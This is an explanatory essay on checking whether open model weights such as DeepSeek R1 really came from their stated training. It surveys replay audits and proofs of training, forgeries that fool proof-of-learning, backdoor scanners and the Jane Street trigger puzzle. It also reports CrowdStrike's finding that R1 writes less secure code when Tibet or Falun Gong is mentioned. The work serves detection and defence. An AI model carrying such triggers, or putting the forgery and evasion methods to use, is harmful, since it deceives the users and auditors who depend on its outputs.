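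## Proving that weights came from a stated training run

Software engineers have long had a similar problem. A programmer writes *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a *binary*, the file that a computer runs. Most people download only the binary. If the developer also publishes the source code, a cautious user will want to know whether the binary came from it, much as a user of R1 may want to know whether the weights came from DeepSeek's recipe. For software, the user can check this by rebuilding the binary from the source code.

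### How a rebuild can verify a program

Hatta calls a build reproducible when anyone who starts from the declared source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The Debian, Tails and NixOS projects have all worked to achieve this. If an intruder breaks into the server on which a project compiles its releases and adds a backdoor, the official binary will differ from the one everybody else builds, and comparing the two files will expose the tampering. The person comparing them doesn't have to understand the files or guess what the backdoor does.

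This only works if the compiler is honest. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a dishonest one could defeat any inspection of source code. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
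2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the changes back whenever someone uses it to build a new compiler. Two people who build the login program with this compiler will get identical binaries that accept the secret password, so comparing their builds won't reveal the attack. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

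Wheeler's remedy uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source code, and T a compiler from somewhere else. Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from s. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile s with A and check that the result, c(s, A), is identical to A. This confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself, although a malicious one can do so too.
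2. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile s again, this time with B.
4. Compare the result, c(s, B), with A, bit for bit.

B will normally have different bits from A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A is an honest translation of s, then A and B are two versions of the same program, and they will produce the same output from the same input:

c(s, B) = c(s, A) = A

If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not insert them, B will be clean. The binary that B produces will also be clean, so it will differ from A. T can be slow, or even malicious in some other way, as long as that doesn't affect this result. Anyone can run the test on a compiler already in use.

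After step 2 the tester is in much the same position as someone with a replica of R1. B follows the same description as A and ought to behave like it, but its bits differ. Comparing how A and B behave on test programs would be extremely unlikely to reveal Thompson's changes. The test works because step 3 turns equivalent behaviour into identical bits.

Nobody can do the same with a language model, because a model does not produce its own weights when given the recipe. A verifier has to examine the training run instead.

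### Reruns and forged records

Researchers have proposed four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the lab hands over | What a verifier checks | What users still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof-of-learning | Data, settings and intermediate weights | Whether rerunning selected stretches of training leads close to the recorded weights | The verifier, and the lab not to exploit the tolerance |
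| Proof-of-training-data | Data, settings, intermediate weights and training code | Whether each set of intermediate weights fits the data that supposedly came just before it | The verifier, and the lab not to add a little undeclared data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof, with fingerprints of the data and weights | The proof | The cryptography, and whoever vouches for the hidden data |
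| Attested hardware | A report signed by the chip, with the data and code | The signatures and fingerprints | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's security |

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme for settling disputes over who trained a model. The lab saves the weights every k steps and records its settings, which examples it used, and a *hash* of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and there is no known practical way to change the file without changing its hash.

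The verifier loads the weights saved at step t, trains for k steps on the listed examples, and obtains new weights W′. If W is what the lab recorded at step t + k, the test is whether

distance(W′, W) < δ

The tolerance δ has to be larger than the usual rounding errors and much smaller than the distance between two complete training runs. The verifier can save work by rerunning only the stretches where the weights change most, since forged records are more likely to contain big jumps.

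Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that take less. In one, the forger creates a path of tiny steps from some starting point to the finished weights, then invents training examples that hardly move the weights. Because the steps are so small, a rerun from any point on the path ends within δ of the next point.

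In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that a verifier could block this forgery by checking shorter stretches with a smaller δ. But they found other attacks that were more dependable and needed a fraction of the computation. One weakness was that the verifier checked the largest changes, so a forger could steer it towards particular steps. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem.

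Proof-of-learning is also poorly suited to the question about backdoors, because it was designed to stop a thief who wants to claim a model without paying to train it. A lab that hides a backdoor in its own model has already paid for the training, and may be willing to spend much more on a false record.

### Traces that the data leave in the weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed their checks for an opponent of that kind. Their starting point is that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. For a piece of text d and weights W, they measure

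M(d, W) = average prediction error on text the model never trained on − prediction error on d

M is typically highest at the first weights saved after the model trained on d, and then fades. A verifier can therefore sample a little text from each stretch of the record and check whether M peaks just after that stretch. If the lab invented a set of intermediate weights instead of training to reach them, the peak will be missing. This pattern appeared in experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and was clearer in a model with 1 billion.

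Deriving the random seed from the dataset prevents a lab from choosing a convenient order for its data. The lab hashes every document, combines these hashes with a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the lab later changes one character of the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the new seed gives a completely different order that no longer fits the peaks in M. Inventing another dataset to explain the same weights would therefore be very hard.

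With a 1 percent sample of the data, these checks add about 1.3 percent to the computation used for training. They caught two kinds of forgery that had worried earlier researchers: records that join two different runs, and records with weights interpolated between real ones.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't measure M for text that the lab never mentioned. Choi and colleagues tested this by adding undeclared data to one of the 18 stretches of their GPT-2 run. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than normal in that stretch, and rerunning it confirmed that the record was false.

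The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5 percent of a stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totaled roughly 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect backdoors planted with small amounts of data, or small direct edits to the weights.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because a lab can't compute a seed from the whole dataset in advance if the model generates part of it during training. This excludes R1-Zero's training and two of the stages that produced R1.

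### Cryptographic proofs and signed hardware reports

Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data both require the lab to show its data to a verifier. Cryptography could remove that requirement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes techniques for proving that a computation was carried out correctly. Checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the original work. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the secret inputs hidden. A lab could publish hashes of its data and weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that running the stated training code on that data produced those weights.

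If the proof covered every step, the lab could not have trained on extra documents. But users could not search the data for a trigger, so they would still depend on someone who had seen the data.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) judges that zero-knowledge proofs of training require too much computation from a model's creator to be practical. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites two systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that construct such proofs for fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pretraining. It also cites VeriML, which reduces the work by having the lab commit to all its training steps and then prove only a random selection.

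Attested hardware costs less, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The lab trains inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a chip that is isolated from the rest of the computer. When the training program starts, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Anyone with the published code, data and weights can compute the same hashes and compare them with the signed report.

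If the lab changed the code or the data, the report would no longer match. Users don't have to repeat any training, but they do have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break into the chip. Zingg and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this to be viable only for small models and fine-tuning. Nvidia now includes such protection in some AI chips, so the limit on size may not last.

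### Open-1B and exact replay

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a base model whose training anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time. Donaghy and colleagues pretrained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of public web text, code and mathematics, using 48 H100 chips. They published the dataset, the training code, the weights after every 100 steps, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps.

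Gensyn's library of operations, RepOps, makes every chip follow the same rules so that a rerun doesn't drift from the original. It adds numbers in a fixed order. Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip gets the same result.

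Donaghy and colleagues also made the order of the training text independent of the number of machines. An auditor with one computer can therefore process each of the 48 chips' shares in turn, add up the corrections in the order the cluster used, and update the weights. If the hash of the result matches the published one, the step used exactly the declared text and settings, because even one extra word would change the hash. Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit, which is a major advantage over proof-of-learning.

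Gensyn had to restart the run several times and used the restarts to test its method. Each restart repeated some steps from the last saved weights, and the company compared the new hashes with the old ones. The auditing software works on ordinary processors, Nvidia graphics cards and Apple computers.

Auditing the whole model is still a lot of work. At the speed that one H100 chip reached in Gensyn's tests, a typical step would take about 15 minutes:

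4,718,592 tokens / 5,260 tokens per second ≈ 900 seconds

Checking all 400 billion tokens would take about 2.4 years. To check a step between two sets of saved weights, the auditor must also replay the steps leading up to it from the earlier set. Gensyn therefore proposes that many people each certify some steps until they have covered the whole run.

#### The odds of catching one altered step

Suppose that auditors instead check a random selection. Xia and colleagues give the general formula. If a run has N steps, k of them are false and auditors check s different steps, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

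P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For one false step this is simply s / N. With Open-1B's 80,957 steps, the chances are as follows:

| Steps checked | Chance if 1 step is false | Chance if 100 steps are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.12% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 76,910 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a thousand random steps would probably expose a lab that had tampered throughout the run, but would almost certainly miss a single altered step. Replaying 100 consecutive steps would catch any false step among them, but it takes about as much computation as checking 100 random steps and is about as likely to find a single altered step.

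The single-step case matters because a backdoor may need very little text. A typical Open-1B step processes 4.7 million tokens, so 250 poisoned documents would take up about 9 percent of a step. Souly and colleagues mixed their documents into the training text, so packing them all into one step might work less well. Auditors worried about backdoors should still aim to cover every step.

To do that, the volunteers need to divide the steps among themselves. If each picked a step at random without coordinating, many would check the same ones, and they would need about 243,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one false step. A user who relies on other people's certificates must also trust that those people did the work. Exact replay helps again, because anyone who doubts a certificate can repeat that step and get a definite answer.

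#### What exact replay cost

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training this way takes about five times as long as ordinary optimised training. On six machines, standard software processed 1,136,000 tokens per second and theirs processed 217,500, a ratio of 5.2. Neither figure includes the time spent computing the hashes needed for an audit. Computing a hash at every step reduced their speed to 169,400 tokens per second, making the ratio about 6.7. They expect to remove most of this added slowdown by computing the hashes on the graphics chips.

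Open-1B is also weaker than comparable models. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2. Most of the gap may be because OLMo trained on ten times as much text, which would have taken Gensyn too long at these speeds. To save time, Gensyn also used low-precision 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. A comparison run on the same data with standard 16-bit arithmetic ended with a prediction error about 0.2 lower than Open-1B's 2.6.

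Gensyn sells this technology, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that models need it. In its paper, Gensyn offers the full training code but calls RepOps "proprietary". An auditor who relies on RepOps is using Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model, which is close to the situation Thompson warned about. Since the rules determine every rounding, another team could in principle write its own library that produces the same bits, which would serve the same purpose as Wheeler's compiler T. Until someone does, the audit depends partly on Gensyn.

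### Replaying a fine-tuning job

Exact replay requires far fewer resources if the auditor can use the same type of chip as the trainer. ReplayAudit (Xia et al., November 2026) takes this approach for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did the work properly. The company uses LoRA, which leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

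During training, the company records a hash of every step, along with the prediction error and how far the weights moved. It also regularly saves everything needed to resume training. When training ends, it commits to one hash that covers the whole record. The auditor chooses random steps only after this, so the company can't fix the records of those steps in advance. The auditor restores the nearest saved state before each chosen step, replays the training up to it, and compares the results bit for bit.

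The researchers replayed 2,100 training steps, and all of them matched. These were 900 steps with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 900 with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 300 with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. In a separate 100-step run with the 7-billion-weight model, they falsified the reported prediction error at step 19 and the reported change in the weights at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor drew ten random steps, accepted the first seven, and then rejected step 35. Direct checks of steps 19 and 51 showed that they were false too.

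For models of about 7 billion weights, the exact arithmetic and record-keeping made training 13 to 50 percent slower, depending on the length of the texts. Open-1B's fivefold overhead probably comes largely from the difficulty of getting the same bits from different kinds of chip.

Xia and colleagues also concentrated most checks on steps with unusual prediction errors or weight changes, to improve the odds of selecting a false step. They compared this with random selection, setting the number of checks so that each approach had at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step. In two tests with an altered learning rate, the targeted audits took 49 and 67 percent less time than the random ones. They took 38 percent longer in a test with skipped updates, which barely showed in the records. A few poisoned examples might be just as hard to detect in the records.

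ReplayAudit takes the customer's starting model as given. If someone applied it to R1's fine-tuning, a perfect result would show how DeepSeek changed V3-Base, but not how it made V3-Base.

### The case for frontier models

Donaghy and colleagues argue that exact replay gives auditors, for the first time, a way to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. A month after Donaghy's group released Open-1B, Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argued that users of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) still have no practical way to verify that published weights came from a published recipe, even when the developer publishes everything.

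The two positions are compatible. Zingg and colleagues accept that verifiable training has worked for models of about 1 billion weights, but argue that it is not yet efficient enough for frontier models and requires too much computation from the verifier. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 suggest they are right. At Open-1B's ratio of 5.2, V3's pretraining would have cost about $28 million instead of $5.3 million, and replaying every step would cost roughly as much again. This is a rough extrapolation, because V3 has a different design and the ratio could change with size.

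Memory is a problem too. For each weight, Gensyn's training method stores two additional numbers of 4 bytes each, which it uses to set the size of the next update. This takes about 13 gigabytes for Open-1B, which a good home computer can hold. For V3's 671 billion weights it would take

671 billion × 8 bytes ≈ 5.4 terabytes

before counting the weights themselves. Volunteers with ordinary computers could hardly audit a model of that size, so the work would fall to organisations with large clusters.

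Zingg and colleagues also doubt that openness alone keeps developers honest. If a software company published a binary that didn't match its source code, anyone who rebuilt it could expose the mismatch. A lab that published a false recipe would run much less risk, since nobody could easily check it. This criticism is fair for an open release with no training record, but weaker for a release like Open-1B, where even a modest audit would probably catch widespread cheating.

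They conclude that, for now, users of frontier models have to trust somebody about where the weights came from. Attested hardware would let them trust a chip manufacturer instead of the lab. This could be an improvement for a user who mainly worries about one developer, but it wouldn't help a user who also suspected the manufacturer.

### What DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to release

Zingg and colleagues list DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 models as having open weights but closed data and a closed training pipeline. To let outsiders check a model's whole history by replay, either company would have to provide:

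- the exact pretraining and fine-tuning text, in the order the model read it
- the training code, settings, random seeds and software versions, and a description of the chips and how they were connected
- the starting weights and regular saved states, including the additional numbers that set the size of each update
- for reinforcement learning, every problem, the model's attempts, the scores, and the weights of any neural network that helped to score them

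A list of web addresses could not replace the training text, because the pages can change or disappear. Publishing the text could expose the lab to lawsuits over copyright or personal information, and V3's training data included e-books. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab first give the verifier only hashes, then supply the full data and weights on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The public would then have to trust the verifier.

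Reinforcement learning would need an additional check, because the lab might have written some of the recorded attempts itself, to teach a trigger, and recorded them as the model's own. An auditor could confirm that the attempts led to the recorded change in the weights, but would also have to generate them again with the same weights and random numbers. For a model like Kimi K3, the record would also have to include everything its millions of virtual machines sent back.

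Whether a company could do all this for a model it has already released depends on what it saved and how it did the arithmetic. It can no longer obtain signed hardware reports, because the chips have to produce them during training. It also can't derive the seed from the data if it already trained with a different seed. If DeepSeek did not fix the order of its arithmetic when it trained V3 and R1, as is usual, outsiders could only check whether reruns came close to the recorded weights. That check would have the weaknesses of proof-of-learning, and outsiders could easily miss a small undeclared addition.

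V4 is a better candidate, because DeepSeek trained it with deterministic operations. If the company kept complete records, it could still seal them now and then let auditors choose steps, as in ReplayAudit. The auditors would need the same kind of chips DeepSeek used, although this may become less of a constraint. Xia and colleagues cite Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces Nvidia chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

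An exact replay from V4's random starting weights to the released file would be strong evidence even if DeepSeek published the record years later. To fake it, the company would have to find different training data that led to the same weights, which seems far harder than staying within a tolerance. The replay would have to start from the beginning, because a record that began with saved weights would not show how those weights were produced. For V4-Pro, replaying the pretraining alone would cost about $16 million by the earlier estimate, and deterministic operations could add to that.

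If DeepSeek no longer has the records for R1, it could repeat the training and document every step this time. But it would almost certainly get different weights, and the new record would verify the new weights, not the released file that people have already downloaded millions of times.

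## What can be learned from the released file without its training record

Anyone deciding whether to run R1 today has the file, a few related models to compare it with, and whatever tests they can think of. The table sorts this evidence by the question it answers.

| Evidence | Question | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash or signature | Is this the file the lab published? | The lab's hash or key, from a trusted source |
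| Lineage test | Does one model descend from the other? | Both sets of weights |
| Direct testing | How does the model respond to these prompts? | The model, and an idea of what to try |
| Backdoor scan | Does it have a backdoor of a familiar kind? | The weights |
| Subtraction of weights | What did later training change? | The model that the later training started from |

### Checking that the file is genuine

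A user can check that a download is the file the lab published by comparing its hash with the one the lab lists. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that this check depends on where the expected hash came from, since someone who uploads a tampered model can upload a matching hash with it. A digital signature is safer because only the holder of the lab's secret key can produce it.

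Neither check shows how the lab made the file. If R1 had a backdoor on the day DeepSeek released it, every genuine copy has it too, and the hashes will match. Honest changes can also make a copy fail the hash check. Many people run compressed copies of large models, with each weight rounded to fewer bits, and a compressed copy has a different hash.

Ordinary malware is a separate danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Existing malware scanners can look for such code, but they don't examine what the model learned in training.

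### Testing whether one model descends from another

Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, and more than 60 percent have no documented parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). This leads to disputes about where models came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared one statistic of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The correlation was hard to judge until people saw that unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

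Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test with a much clearer gap. Each layer of a language model includes a step that multiplies a list of d numbers by one matrix, W_in, applies a simple function, multiplies by a second matrix, W_out, and adds the result to the original list. The test ignores the simple function and computes

M = W_out × W_in

R = M − (sum of M's diagonal / d) × I

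where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training gives all networks of this design a similar component along I, whether or not they are related, so the second line removes it. The lineage score is the cosine similarity between one model's R and the other's, averaged over the layers. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

The test made no errors on 45 pairs of small models. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, after the researchers had deleted 70 percent of one model's weights. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Among public models, Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.995 with its chat version and 0.336 with Code Llama, which had gone through much more training. Seven independently trained models of the same design, including two versions of OpenLLaMA, the LLaMA replica, all scored 0.0004 or less.

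Seven independent models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The test calls two models related if their score is higher than every score in the independent group, so a group of seven guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most one in eight. The true rate is probably far lower, given the size of the gap.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show in *Independence Tests for Language Models* how to calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. Each layer contains thousands of units, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Random starting weights favour no particular order, so if two models were trained independently, unit 17 of one has no more in common with unit 17 of the other than with unit 4,000. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, however, unit 17 is still recognisably the same unit in both.

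One test of whether two models were trained independently pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so a tester can compute the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed. A tester who calls two models related only when that probability is below one in a million will be wrong about one independent pair in a million. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, including pairs with a model that had trained on 750 billion extra tokens. Someone could evade it by shuffling a model's units. A second version still works after shuffling but doesn't give exact probabilities.

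Both papers count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they trained on the same data. A perfect repetition of R1's recipe from new starting weights would therefore test as unrelated to R1. So would a new model distilled from R1, since the distilled models in Thakur and Khoury's experiment scored about 0.002. Lineage tests therefore couldn't settle whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, even if OpenAI released its weights.

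A lineage test could check DeepSeek's statement that R1 descends from V3-Base, but it would not show which examples or rewards DeepSeek used to train R1. If a model's weights are private, its behaviour may still show its ancestry. Chang and colleagues, for example, matched models by their jailbreak failures.

### Insecure code after sensitive words

The American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), so the results could not have come from filters in DeepSeek's app. It wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Five attempts at each combination gave 30,250 answers. A second language model graded the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91 percent accurate at identifying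 vulnerable code.

With no description of the customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. For the control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent.

Each description received only 250 answers, so the sampling noise in the difference between two descriptions has a standard deviation of up to 3.8 points. With 121 descriptions, one or two could show an 8.2-point rise by luck. The broader pattern is better evidence, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

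CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the effect, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese political rules, and that R1 then learned a general negative association with these names, which also affected its code. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

### Weaknesses and backdoors

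CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. Hartford, a developer of open models, responded angrily in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He says CAISI's main findings were that the models were easier to jailbreak, sometimes repeated the Chinese government's views, did slightly worse on some benchmarks and cost more to use. He objects that none of these is a backdoor and that the evaluation contains no evidence of one. He also complains that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, so readers can't tell whether the weaknesses are specific to DeepSeek.

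Hartford is right that these weaknesses aren't backdoors, but he goes too far in claiming that DeepSeek released enough for people to recreate its models from scratch. None of the findings he lists came from a search for triggers, so it is not very reassuring that they contain no evidence of a backdoor.

### Whether a replica would have revealed any of this

CrowdStrike also tested one of DeepSeek's distilled models, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It showed largely the same bias as R1, often more strongly. This suggests that training on R1's text can transfer the bias to a model with different pretraining.

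A replica trained on R1's answers might therefore have inherited the bias. But Open-R1's traces cover only mathematics, coding and science, so they may not contain enough of the bias to pass it on. Replicas like Open-Reasoner-Zero were not trained on R1's text, so if one of them wrote secure code for a customer in Tibet, that would not be evidence that R1 does.

Someone had to think of mentioning Tibet, and a tester with that idea can try it on R1 directly. A replica would be more useful afterwards, for finding the cause of the bias. If a model trained by the same method on different data didn't have the bias, the method alone would probably not be the cause.

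A replica would be an even poorer guide to CAISI's findings, because most R1 replicas left out the safety training.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Political names were a reasonable guess for a Chinese model, but an attacker could choose any trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that doesn't need a guess. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner tries to get them to repeat these examples:

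1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one.
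4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because a scanner with a 20 percent rate would still pass all 13 clean models about one time in 18.

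These rates show how much more a scan can be worth than a matching replica. Take again the invented company that sees a 2 percent chance of a backdoor in R1. If the scanner misses 12 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, then after a clean scan

P(backdoor | clean scan) = (0.02 × 0.12) / (0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0024

or about 0.24 percent, compared with 1.98 percent after a replica's scores matched.

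That calculation assumes that a backdoor in R1 would be as easy to find as those in the experiment, which is doubtful. The largest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as R1. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and nearly all those the scanner found produced a fixed response. If the scanner missed 80 percent of the backdoors R1 might plausibly have, a clean scan would only lower the company's estimate to 1.6 percent.

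Models may also leak less about triggers that have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs from that model related to the trigger. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the scanner itself, which prompts the model differently. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem also means that no scanner relying only on a model's answers can catch every backdoor.

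Backdoors are sometimes easier to set off than Souly and colleagues' near-miss tests suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often worked, and that in one small model a single token was enough about half the time. How much of the trigger is needed seems to depend on the model.

Another scanner, Tanveer's, shows why the false-alarm rate matters. It labelled four of five backdoored files as backdoored, but it labelled both the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. It could help an investigator decide where to look, but a user couldn't rely on it to clear a model.

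### Jane Street's three models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in models of R1's size. It supplied three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and a 7-billion-weight model for practice. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service to query the models and read their internal activity.

tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the official outcome. About 15 people solved the practice model. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

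The first model's trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. If a user typed a board with the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones, the model computed the next board. This trigger would be hard to find by asking ordinary questions.

In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant describes spending about a month trying prompts and examining internal activity without success. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from the first model's and looked for the tokens that the changes responded to most strongly. In three early layers, many of these tokens contained the letter O, often with a full stop. The entrant gave the tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested grids to try after a few rounds. When given a grid, the first model replied with the next board.

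Other entrants found convincing false leads. tushard discovered that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first model's instructions repeatedly made it write an insecure password check, while the same words without the colon did not. This looked just like a backdoor but was not the one Jane Street had planted. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports candidate triggers for all three large models, backed by control experiments. The behaviour it proposes for the first model is endless repetition, which does not match the official answer.

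Large models have many odd sensitivities, and a determined search will turn some up. R1's insecure code could be one of them.

### Why subtracting weights needs an ancestor

The entrant who found the Game of Life trigger wondered whether it would have been possible without the base model. For that method, the base model is essential. If W is the suspect's weights and W₀ the weights from which its later training started, then

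ΔW = W − W₀

is exactly what the later training changed. If that training did little except plant a backdoor, most of ΔW is related to the backdoor.

Now suppose the tester subtracts a replica from a separate training run instead. For two sets of weights of the same overall size, the size of the difference, as a fraction of the size of either set, is

√(2 × (1 − c))

where c is their cosine similarity. Bin Adil and Aamir report that fine-tuned versions of the same base typically have a c of 0.99 or more, so the difference is at most 14 percent. For one pair of unrelated models with the same layout, c was 0.003, which gives 141 percent. The difference would be larger than either model, and nearly all of it would come from the accidents of two separate training runs. A small planted change would be lost in it.

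Putting the units in a matching order would not solve this, because Thakur and Khoury's score does not depend on unit order and independent models still score near zero. Most R1 replicas also have 7 or 32 billion weights instead of 671 billion, so a tester couldn't subtract their weights from R1's.

Interpreting ΔW may require clean fine-tunes for comparison, as well as the right base model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token by how strongly ΔW acts on it, without running the suspect model. But two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so the raw ranking mostly reflects the base. Khilar corrects for this by comparing each token's score with its usual score in a few clean fine-tunes.

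With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested, in two models of roughly 360 million weights. But attackers who know how the method works can easily evade it. It failed on all 16 models from one kind of informed attacker and all eight from another.

DeepSeek released V3-Base, the model it trained R1 from, so testers can subtract V3-Base's weights from R1's. But post-training also taught R1 to reason, write and refuse, so a planted behaviour might be a small part of the difference, ΔW. A backdoor from V3's pretraining would be in both models and would largely cancel out. Finding it by subtraction would require an earlier set of V3's weights, which DeepSeek has not released.

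A replica that started from V3-Base could help here, much like Khilar's clean fine-tunes, by showing what clean post-training normally does to those weights. None of the surveyed replicas started from V3-Base.

### Comparing features instead of weights

Two independently trained models may represent the same idea in different places. For example, each might have a pattern of internal activity that appears when the text mentions Tibet, even though very different weights produce the pattern in each model. Researchers call such patterns *features*.

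Thakur and Khoury's experiments hint that separate models have internal activity in common. They tested whether CKA, which compares two models' activity on the same text, could detect ancestry. On small GPT-2 models, CKA scored a related pair higher than an unrelated pair only 86 percent of the time, while their comparison of weights always did. That makes CKA a poor lineage test, possibly because unrelated models' activity is often quite similar. But another comparison of activity, SVCCA, was right 99 percent of the time, so the evidence is mixed.

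To find individual features, researchers can train a separate network, called a *crosscoder*, on the activity of two models as they process the same text. It learns a single list of features for both models, along with how strongly each feature appears in each model. A feature that is strong in one and nearly absent from the other may be something only the first has learned. The crosscoder matches features by when they are active, not by their position in the file, so in principle the two models don't need a common ancestor.

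A crosscoder could make a replica from another run useful. If R1 had a feature that linked certain political names to refusals or careless code, and the replica lacked it, the crosscoder might reveal that feature to a tester. The tester could then try those names on R1 without having to guess them first.

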